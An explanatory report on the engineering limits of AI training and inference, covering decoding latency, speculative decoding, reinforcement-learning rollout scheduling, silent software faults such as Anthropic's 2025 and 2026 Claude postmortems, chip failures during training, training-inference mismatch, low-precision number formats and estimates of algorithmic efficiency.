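Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches for the best way to divide a three-month run among chips. They looked for the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

| Hardware and method | Largest run before utilisation drops |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with ordinary links | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
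| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| All chips linked as fast as those inside one server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of these hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Ordinary H100 servers, batches growing with the cube root of compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Batch size matters more than any of the hardware changes. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row rather optimistic, and they assume throughout that chips never fail.

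For runs between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, extra chips would still help, but less and less. Doubling their number might make a run 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast. At the latency limit, doubling them would not make it any faster.

If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027. Faster links could postpone the drop in utilisation. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, specialised links already on sale in 2024 would allow efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP. At 2024 rental prices, such a run would cost over a trillion dollars, so developers may well run out of money before they reach the hardware's limit.

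### One token at a time

In decoding, the chain consists of tokens. For each token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory again, because the much faster storage beside its arithmetic units is too small to hold them.

If a model's parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 8 terabytes per second, each token takes at least 12.5 milliseconds. The model therefore produces at most 80 tokens per second, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 21 minutes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so the same reasoning would take 50 minutes.

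The arithmetic takes hardly any time. If each parameter occupies one byte, the model has 100 billion parameters, and each token needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second finishes that in 0.2 milliseconds and spends the rest of the 12.5 milliseconds waiting for its memory. Operators use this time to answer many people at once. Once the chip has read a parameter, it can apply it to the next token of 50 conversations almost as quickly as to one. Buying more chips therefore lets a company serve more people, but it doesn't make anyone's answer arrive sooner.

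Mixture-of-experts models are faster because each token needs only some of their parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives 16 billion active parameters out of 552 billion, not counting a separate memory table. At one byte each, a system that reads 8 terabytes per second could read the active parameters in 2 milliseconds, which allows 500 tokens per second. The advantage shrinks when many people share the chips, because their tokens need different experts, so the chips read most of the model anyway.

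Several chips can also share the reading for a single answer. If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer, the reading takes only about 1.6 milliseconds per token. But after each multiplication, the chips have to combine their partial results before any can go on. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put one such exchange among eight chips at about 10 microseconds. A network with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer spends 2 milliseconds per token on these exchanges, which brings the total to 3.6 milliseconds, or about 280 tokens per second.

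| Chips sharing one model | Reading, per token | Exchanges, per token | Tokens per second | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | none | 80 | 21 minutes |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 2 ms | 280 | 6 minutes |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 2 ms | 460 | 3.7 minutes |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2 ms | 500 | 3.3 minutes |

This is another example of Amdahl's law. The table makes the larger groups of chips look better than they are in practice, because an exchange among 64 chips usually takes longer than one among eight.

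Speculative decoding reduces the number of steps the large model must run one after another. A small, fast network drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single reading of its parameters. It can check them together because they are already drafted, so it doesn't have to produce one before checking the next. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and supplies the next token itself.

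DeepSeek drafts five tokens at a time this way. If the large model accepted each drafted token with a probability of 80%, one reading would yield 3.7 tokens on average. At 50%, it would yield only 2. Drafting further ahead doesn't help much, because even an endless draft would yield only 5 tokens at 80%. Checking tokens that the model then rejects wastes arithmetic, which matters on a busy system. DeepSeek's software therefore checks fewer drafted tokens when that would let the system as a whole produce more.

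Eight chips and a drafter with 80% acceptance could together cut the 21 minutes to about a minute and a half, ignoring drafting time. With unlimited chips, it would still take nearly a minute.

### How long should a model reason?

The simplest way to shorten the wait is to have the model reason less. Many AI products offer this as an "effort" setting, and DeepSeek trained its model to follow one. During reinforcement learning, each attempt had a requested effort between 1 and 100 and lost some of its reward for every token of reasoning. The penalty per token shrank exponentially as the requested effort rose, so the model learned to reason at length only when asked to.

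Most people never change such a setting, so the default matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a default that the company got wrong in 2026 in Claude Code, its programming assistant. When Anthropic added the Opus 4.6 model in February, it set the default effort to high, and some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter delays on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March.

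Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the high default, after users said they preferred more intelligence by default and would choose lower effort for simple tasks. The complaints are an imperfect measure of what users prefer, because two other changes that spring also lowered the quality of answers, one of them while medium was still the default. Still, a difference that looked slight in tests was apparently large enough to notice in daily work.

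### A training step lasts as long as its longest rollout

Slow decoding also holds up reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the training software waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before it updates the parameters. If the longest rollout has 100,000 tokens and the model writes 80 per second, each update takes at least 21 minutes. At that rate, the four weeks that Reflection AI spent on Beam's reinforcement learning would have allowed about 1,900 updates, whether the company had 10,500 chips or a million.

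Most rollouts are much shorter than the longest, so most of the chips finish early and wait. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured this waiting with two open models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. They usually ran four engines, each a group of chips holding a full copy of the model. In one workload, half of the responses had fewer than 77 tokens, but one in a hundred had more than about 2,700.

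Depending on the workload, rollouts took 50 to 76% of a training step's time, and the engines were idle for 17 to 57% of that time spent on rollouts. Doubling the number of engines from four to eight in one workload shortened the rollouts only from 90.0 to 86.2 seconds, while the idle share rose from 17% to 37%.

Better planning barely helped either. Gholipour and colleagues gave a dispatcher the length of every response in advance, which no real system could have, and it used the lengths to choose an engine for each request. This saved only 0.2%, because the step was already almost as short as its longest response, which took about 88 seconds on any engine.

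A scheduler called TAILROLL moves requests from crowded engines to idle ones after the responses have started, because a response gets its tokens faster when fewer others share its engine. With 256 requests on an engine, each ran at half the speed of a request that had the engine to itself. TAILROLL can also stop a very long response once at least three others for the same task have finished, and leave the unfinished text out of training.

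On competition mathematics with long reasoning, TAILROLL cut total training step time by 21% with a response limit of 8,000 tokens and by 22% with a limit of 16,000. On most of the other workloads, which replayed response lengths from recorded traffic, the idle share fell sharply but the rollouts took almost as long as before. Freeing one engine saves no time if the step is still waiting for a response on another engine.

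Even the gains in mathematics came largely from stopping responses. In the 8,000-token test, stopping responses alone cut rollout time by 25%, while moving requests alone cut it by 12%. The 16,000-token result is less certain because the fastest engine in the TAILROLL run was 1.6 times as fast as the slowest, and Gholipour and colleagues regarded a run as comparable only if that ratio was at most 1.3.

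Stopping long responses might also damage the training. The most difficult problems often need the longest solutions, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DORA* that these are the most valuable rollouts to learn from. Gholipour and colleagues saw no loss of reward when they stopped at most 5% of responses in a step. When they raised the cap to 10%, the reward fell below that of ordinary training and the rollouts took longer. They ran each mathematics test only once, with the 14-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how many responses could be stopped without harm when training a larger model.

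Idle chips can help with the longest response by taking over part of the model that is writing it, as the eight chips did above. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *BatchGen*, use this method for large batches of requests and also move requests between chips. In a production record of responses from DeepSeek's R1 model, the longest was 9.2 times the length that 95% of responses stayed under. The researchers estimate that existing systems lose 10 to 70% of the performance their chips could achieve because of imbalances of this kind. On 128 chips, their system finished batches up to 2.3 times as fast, although part of the gain came from grouping tokens that needed the same experts.

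### Learning from out-of-date attempts

Many developers no longer wait for the longest rollout. In asynchronous training, the software updates the parameters as soon as enough rollouts have finished, while the engines continue generating the rest. DeepSeek now does this for nearly all its reinforcement learning. Whenever enough rollouts have finished, its system starts a new group on the next task, which keeps the number in progress steady. The company reports that generating rollouts has become substantially more efficient.

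The disadvantage is stale data. By the time a long rollout finishes, the training software may have updated the model's parameters several times, so the rollout shows what an earlier version would do. It may contain mistakes that the current version no longer makes, and it can't show any new mistakes the current version makes.

Training software can partly correct for this. Suppose the earlier version gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current version gives it 0.3. The software then multiplies that token's weight in the update by 1.5. If the two versions differ a lot, some weights become extreme and a few rollouts could dominate the update. The usual method therefore limits the effect of extreme weights, which makes training steadier but leaves the correction incomplete.

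Developers also have to decide what to do with the rollouts that are still running when an update arrives. Hu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Meituan, compare the main options:

| Treatment of an unfinished rollout | Cost |
|---|---|
| Wait for it before updating | Most chips stand idle |
| Discard it | The model learns from too few long solutions |
| Continue it with the new parameters | The engine has to process the text so far again, and one rollout mixes several versions of the model |
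| Finish it with the old parameters | It arrives late, and the engines have to hold several versions at once |

Hu and colleagues' system, DORA, finishes each rollout with the parameters it started with. As old rollouts end, it switches engines to the newest parameters. In tests on public benchmarks, DORA processed up to 2.12 times as much training data in the same time as ordinary training, and the model learned equally well. The team also used DORA on thousands of chips to train a model with about 500 billion parameters, where rollouts ran up to 6.2 times as fast. Both figures are the highest the team reported from tests of its own system.

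Even DORA eventually has to wait for a slow rollout. To keep the data from becoming too old, it allows only a fixed number of model versions at a time, and it retires the oldest only after all its rollouts have finished. With four versions, the model can go through about four updates while the longest rollout runs, instead of one. In the example with 100,000-token rollouts, that would raise the maximum from about 1,900 updates in four weeks to about 7,700. A developer who wants more updates has to allow older data, speed up decoding or set tasks that the model can finish in fewer tokens.

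## How do software faults make AI systems worse?

Drafting tokens ahead, splitting a model over many chips and overlapping rollouts with updates all save time, but each adds code that can contain bugs. A bug often makes an ordinary program crash or show an error message, but a language model with a bug usually still answers, only less well. A silent error is a software or hardware fault that lowers the quality of results without a crash or warning.

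*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM, a popular program for running models. In Google's Gemma 3 model, some layers let each token draw only on a window of recent text, while others let it draw on all the text so far. vLLM applied the window to every layer, and the model's accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%. When a user asked for the total of a sandwich order, the model gave $29 in a trusted reference program but $100 in vLLM, where it added up the first items correctly and then went wrong. Developers spent months on wrong explanations because nothing had crashed and the answers looked plausible.

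A wrong answer is weak evidence of a software fault, since models make mistakes anyway and the software picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 test questions. Its score will typically differ by about 1.8 points between sets of 500 questions by chance alone. If a fault ruined the answers to 0.8% of requests, the score would fall by only 0.64 points. A developer would need to test each version on about 31,000 questions to distinguish that drop from chance with reasonable confidence.

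### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Software faults can make an AI system's answers worse by sending requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one fault sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had many bad answers and others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message.

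On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some answers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a reply in English might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The hardest fault to find involved a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions for a chip. To choose the next token, Claude's software ranks the tokens by probability. It keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%, and picks one of them at random. Claude's probabilities were in a 16-bit number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. TPUs work most naturally with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time and left others unchanged.

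Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.3012, which becomes 0.3008 in the 16-bit format. One step finds the highest probability using 32 bits. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses the 16-bit values. No token reaches 0.3012, so this step drops the most likely one. The real code was more complicated, but there too, steps run at different precision gave different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped.

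Engineers first noticed the missing token in December 2024, in a setting where the model should always choose the most likely one, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the number formats, rewrote the code and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model settings it returned completely wrong results. Without the workaround, the software again sometimes dropped the most likely token, and Claude continued with a worse one.

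The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and received complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. The company then switched to an exact method, which was no longer much slower.

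Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups of users first, but these checks missed the problems. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may record a success. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Claude runs on three types of chip, and each fault affected different models on different chips, so the complaints seemed random. Complaints began in early August, but the company opened its investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change to the servers. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software, and it planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

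### A forgetful assistant and a limit on words

Claude Code surrounds the model with more software, and its users noticed another decline in the spring of 2026. Anthropic found two causes besides the lower default for reasoning effort.

One was a bug in how Claude Code handled earlier reasoning. When Claude works on a program, its reasoning stays in the conversation, so it can later see why it made an edit. A cache saves the servers from processing the whole conversation again at each turn, but it drops conversations that have been idle for a while. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. The servers had to process the conversation again anyway, and discarding the reasoning would leave less text to process.

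The program should have discarded the earlier reasoning only once each time a user returned, but it did so on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude lost even its reasoning about that task. It forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices. The cache also stopped helping because the text kept changing, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

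The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. They later gave the faulty code changes to two of the company's models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging for automated review, but the test covered only one bug, and the people running it already knew the bug existed.

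The other cause was an instruction in English that Anthropic added on 16 April. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm from the limit. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on 20 April.

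### What public bug records contain

Companies rarely publish accounts this detailed, but open-source projects keep public records of their bugs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five inference engines, the programs that run trained models for users. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 fixed bugs, nearly all from DeepSpeed and Colossal-AI, in software that spreads a model over many chips. Gu and colleagues collected 90 silent errors from the inference engines vLLM and SGLang, and analysed the 70 whose reports developers had closed.

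| Study | Commonest symptoms | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 929 bugs | Crashes (65%), wrong output (13%) | Faulty functions (41%), incompatible hardware or software (29%), configuration (23%) |
| Yu and colleagues, 308 bugs | Crashes, incorrect results, failed installation | Misuse of other code's functions, configuration errors, incorrect implementation, missing checks |
| Gu and colleagues, 70 silent errors | Lower benchmark scores (43.8%) | Logic of the engine (30.6%), definition of the model (25.5%), low-level chip code (24.5%), rounding (19.4%) |

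Crashes probably make up a smaller share of all bugs than of reported ones, because somebody has to notice a bug before reporting it. The reports of wrong output point the same way. Among the cases in which an engine produced unexpected text, the commonest sign was garbled characters (36%), followed by incoherent sentences (20%). A fault that makes a model fail two more questions in a hundred causes neither. (Liu and colleagues use "silent error" only for 12 hidden internal faults, a narrower meaning than here.)

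Some of the bugs that Yu and colleagues describe could spoil or slow an entire run without stopping it. In one version of Colossal-AI, the code that loads the training data kept giving the model the same prompts. In another, a setting for communication between servers was about a million times too large, which slowed the program.

Of the fixes, 48% changed ten lines of code or fewer, but finding those lines is often difficult. One user kept getting warnings from a feature that was switched off, because the program sent numbers stored in one 16-bit format as if they were in another, which turned some of them into infinities. Another bug appeared only when a large model ran on eight powerful chips with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, and a developer couldn't reproduce it on a smaller machine.

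Gu and colleagues built a system, Ekka, to automate part of this search. It runs the same model in the suspect engine and in a reference program that works correctly. An AI agent works out which components correspond and writes code to line up their outputs. For each component, the system then calculates

error ratio = error of the suspect engine / error of the reference program

where both programs use low-precision numbers, and the error is the distance from the reference program's result at full precision. A ratio near 1 means that the suspect engine has only the usual rounding errors. The system looks for the first component at which the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays there. In nearly all sound components it was below 1.41, and in faulty ones it ranged from 3 to more than 1,000.

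In a test on 17 real bugs, Ekka ranked the faulty component among the three most likely causes 80% of the time on the first attempt, at about $30 a case. It also diagnosed four unsolved errors, and the developers confirmed all four diagnoses. These results favour the method somewhat, because the researchers chose bugs they could reproduce and left out nine whose models were too large for their hardware. Ekka also needs a stable error to compare, so it would probably have missed the compiler fault in Claude, which could vanish when engineers switched on debugging tools.

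Bugs can also occur in the general-purpose libraries that all this software uses. An automated search described in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) found 31 silent bugs in two recent versions of PyTorch, the library many of these programs are built on. Only four produced wrong outputs. Most of the others were misleading messages or features that did not work as expected.

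### When a chip fails during training

A training run is more fragile than a service for users, because every update needs results from all the chips. If one chip fails, the others usually have to stop, load a saved copy of the model called a checkpoint, and repeat the work done since it was saved. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Automatic recovery still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

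Newer production figures come from Reflection AI, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes training at Meta. The companies do not measure productive time in exactly the same way.

| Run | Chips | Productive time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | up to 97% |
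| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 95 to 97% |
| Beam, whole pre-training run | 6,144 | 77% |
| Beam, last 3.4 days | 6,144 | 92% |
| Meta, ordinary recovery | about 100,000 | 44% (estimate) |
| Meta, new recovery method | about 100,000 | 80% (estimate) |

Reflection AI's training run lasted 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 103 recoveries, roughly one every five hours. Training typically resumed after 9.7 minutes, but the chips took another 50 minutes to reach 95% of normal speed, and on 19 occasions the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. For the last fifth of the run, the company restarted with better fault detection, different alert thresholds and a new checkpoint schedule. Productive time rose from 73% to 92%, so software and settings that engineers could improve had caused much of the earlier loss.

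With more chips, failures become more frequent and recovery takes longer. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Stopping and restarting takes up to 10 of those minutes, which can leave as few as 8 for training, or 44%. Part of the delay comes from reconnecting all the chips, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000.

Their remedy divides the chips into groups of several thousand. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of every batch. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue with slightly smaller batches. This cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3. The team measured the stall on 98,000 chips but checked the effect on model quality with only 256.

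The 44% figure depends heavily on the failure rate. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, with eight chips per server, a 100,000-chip cluster would fail only once every 50 minutes and would be productive 80% of the time even with the old method. Either very large clusters fail more often than their size alone would suggest, or the two figures come from different ways of counting failures.

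Most failures produce an explicit error. Wan and colleagues studied three months of records from 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance and found that staff or software could usually trace such errors within 2 to 15 minutes. In about 10% of incidents, however, the job hung without an error. Standard software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it reports a hang, and one such case took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose. Another 17% of incidents were deliberate stops to change code or data. If the run then fails, engineers can't easily tell whether the new code or a machine caused the failure.

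Small tests don't reveal every problem. A group of companies training on 504 chips hit a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers, as they report in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). They also looked for an early warning in 751 measurements from the period before ten chip failures, but no single measurement stood out across the different types of failure.

### When a chip miscalculates

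Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause is a hidden defect that shows only under certain conditions or after long use, so a bad chip can pass its factory tests. One bad result can spread quickly in training because every update to the model combines adjustments from all the chips.

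In the 32,000-chip job at Meta, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held those parameters and found the fault there. ByteDance ran more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines causing one such fault.

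*TrainSDC* (2026) points out that a large error caused by data corruption can fade as training continues, while a less noticeable one may bias later updates and do permanent damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training networks with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults briefly raised the loss, and some permanently changed the parameters. Their software largely avoided the damage by repeating a training step when it detected a suspicious update.

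Meta's engineers now check suspect servers by running the same short training job several times and comparing the saved models. If a server is sound, the saved models are identical. The engineers have to switch off some of the faster methods for this test, because their results can vary slightly even on healthy hardware.

The team behind Google's first Gemini models estimated in 2023 that silent data corruption would affect their training every week or two, and Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to it, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Neither figure would include corruption too small to trigger an alarm, so the full extent of the problem is unknown.

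### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Reinforcement learning has a numerical problem even when every chip works. One program generates the rollouts and another trains the model on them, and developers optimise each program for its own job. Even with the same parameters, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order.

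The order in which a computer adds numbers matters because it keeps a limited number of digits. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A large model does billions of such additions for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert, which changes the result further.

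*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which a sentence began "The problem states". The rollout program continued with "that", but the training program gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. Differences this large were rare, and the average difference was small.

To test whether such differences matter, the researchers built a rollout program whose probabilities matched the training program's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model twice, once with this program and once with vLLM, and kept everything else the same. The vLLM run improved at first, but after 280 steps its average reward started falling and went from 0.57 to 0.26. Its score on a mathematics competition dropped from 0.29 to 0.07. With the matching program, the reward rose to 0.75 and the competition score to 0.53.

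A smaller experiment suggests how this happens. In the first ten steps of a run with vLLM, updates moved the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens opposite to the direction the rewards indicated. This never happened with the matching program. In effect, the training software was improving a slightly different model from the one that would generate the next rollouts.

Other researchers doubt that rounding is the whole explanation. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable, and reports that making updates smaller when responses suddenly lengthen keeps the mismatch under control. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, treats the part due to rounding as roughly constant during training. In *ScaleRLT* (2026), the two programs' probabilities differed measurably for most tokens at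 16-bit precision, but in a training run with 512-token responses, only 0.02% of tokens differed enough to fall outside the limits of the usual training method.

These findings can all be true. The paired runs are good evidence that mismatch alone can ruin training, because nothing else differed between them. But they used a simple method without the usual limits on extreme updates, which makes the cause easier to isolate and a collapse more likely. In a further experiment with those limits, a 1.7-billion-parameter model still collapsed, so the limits don't always prevent it. Tests on short responses may also understate the danger, since *ScaleRLT* found its largest differences in the longest responses.

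*FP8-RL* (2026) lists the main remedies: reweighting tokens as in asynchronous training, replaying the rollout program's choice of experts during training, and making both programs calculate in the same way. Exact agreement between the programs is the most thorough remedy, but it rules out some of the optimisations that make each one fast. For Beam, Reflection AI replayed the choice of experts and used 32-bit numbers in the final layer. Beam was still improving when its reinforcement learning ended, so the problem seems manageable at large scale for a team that knows about it.

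### How much do faults cost?

There seems to be no published measurement of how much software faults slow AI development as a whole, but the chip time lost in a single run is fairly easy to estimate. Leaving out the 1.7 days of other work, Reflection AI's pre-training was productive for 83% of the time. Slow restarts also cut its average utilisation from 21% to 18%. Together, these losses mean the run did about 72% of what the same chips could have done without interruptions, so the company needed about 1.4 times as many chips for the same result. If the world's supply of chips grows 2.5 times a year, it takes a little over four months to grow by that much. By the same calculation, raising productive time from 44% to 80% at 100,000 chips is equivalent to about eight months of growth in supply.

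The loss to users is much harder to estimate. Published cases range from a 3% loss on one evaluation to nearly 30% on one benchmark, but they can't be averaged into a typical loss because they include only faults that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Most of these faults disappeared within days or weeks of discovery, so they temporarily held back a particular product but didn't limit what the next model could do.

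Faults in experiments may matter even more. If a silent error makes a good method look bad in a trial run, the developer may abandon the method and never learn of the error. Someone who saw only the failed vLLM run could reasonably have blamed the training method, the tasks or the model, but changing the rollout program was enough to make it work.

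## How much can better software get from the same chips and data?

Software can work correctly and still leave most of a chip's speed unused. In pre-training, Olmo 3 reached 41% of its chips' peak speed and Beam reached 21%. Perfect software could have sped up Olmo 3's pre-training by a factor of at most 2.4 and Beam's by at most 4.8. Larger speedups on the same chips require methods that get the same result with less arithmetic.

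### Where the missing speed goes

Chips spend much of their time moving numbers in and out of memory. In DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model, each block of the network passes four sets of 5,120 numbers per token to the next block, which uses a set of weights to mix them into one. The company's earlier software had to calculate these weights from the same numbers before it could start mixing, so it read the numbers from memory several times. Now each block uses the weights from the block before it, so the software reads the numbers only once. This halves the memory traffic in each block, from about 102,000 numbers per token to 51,000. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a negligible effect on quality. The company uses the faster program to run the finished model, not to pre-train it.

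Chips also wait for one another when the work is uneven. If the busiest expert in a mixture-of-experts model gets 1.5 times the average number of tokens, and all the chips have to wait for it, they are busy for only two-thirds of that step on average. DeepSeek's software keeps a small correction for each expert, which steers tokens away from overused experts and towards underused ones. It keeps separate corrections for text and images, because an expert with too much text and too few images can look balanced in total.

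Schmidt and colleagues point out that memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The software has to store intermediate results and, with the widely used Adam method, two running averages for every parameter. DeepSeek faced the same problem in pre-training with a memory table of 196 billion parameters. It switched to a method that keeps only one average per parameter, which left 196 billion fewer numbers to store.

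Low utilisation isn't always a mistake. Beam sends each token through a few small experts, so its chips probably do less arithmetic for each number they move than Olmo 3's did. If such a design halves utilisation, the run takes as long as before if the arithmetic also halves, and half as long if the arithmetic falls to a quarter.

### Fewer digits, fewer parameters, less stored text

Software can reduce arithmetic and memory use by representing numbers with fewer bits. DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. But four bits allow only 16 patterns. In DeepSeek's format for storing context, these represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Each group of 16 numbers also shares an 8-bit scale factor. If the largest number in a group is 3, the factor is 0.5, and 1.2 is rounded to 1 (2 × 0.5).

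Counting the scale factor, each number takes 4.5 bits on average. The software rounds numbers this way late in training, so the model learns to work with the rounding errors. DeepSeek kept 8 bits for the most recent 128 tokens, where rounding did more harm.

Another way is to use only part of the network for each token. Each layer of V4.1-Flash has 384 small subnetworks called experts, and each token uses six of them, plus one that every token uses. Writing a token takes about 32 billion FLOP, compared with 1.1 trillion if all 552 billion parameters took part. Reading a prompt takes even less computation per token, because the stored context for the upper 20 of the model's 40 layers comes straight from the output of the lower 20, so most of the prompt can skip the upper half. This reduces the active parameters from 16 billion to 8 billion, which helps most with agents that read long files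 and write little.

These ratios exaggerate the gain, because a network that used all its parameters for every token would probably give better answers. The fair comparison is between models of equal quality. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that mixture-of-experts designs cut training compute by a factor of about two.

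Long conversations need a third kind of saving. While a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. In V4.1-Flash, each entry in the cache contains 512 numbers that describe the content and 128 that help the model find it. At about four bits per number, each entry takes up 356 bytes.

The layers in the lower half of the network share three sets of entries, which merge every two tokens into one entry. The layers in the upper half share a single set without merging. A token therefore needs 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes. It would need about 13,500 bytes if all 38 layers that draw on the full text kept their own entry for every token.

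In DeepSeek's model, a text of a million tokens takes up 0.9 gigabytes, about a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed. The format used by DeepSeek's first model would have needed about 390 gigabytes, 437 times as much. The model consults only 512 entries at a time in each layer. As a text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic for each new token increases by only a quarter. These figures come from DeepSeek's own tests.

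### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses the benefit as "effective compute":

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If new methods need a sixth of the compute, 10²⁴ FLOP can do what took 6 × 10²⁴ with the old ones. Higher utilisation doesn't count as a gain here, because it saves time without changing the number of operations.

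Researchers have to infer this factor from models released in different years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into one capability score per model. They then assumed

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share the same training methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To make up for that with compute alone, a developer using the previous year's methods would need e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times as much.

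The estimated annual gain depends heavily on k. It is about 4 times with the k of 0.20 from the Llama 2 family, and about 20 times with the k of 0.12 from Llama 3.1. Including statistical uncertainty, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times.

The calculation also treats all progress that compute doesn't explain as the result of better methods, even when it came from better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

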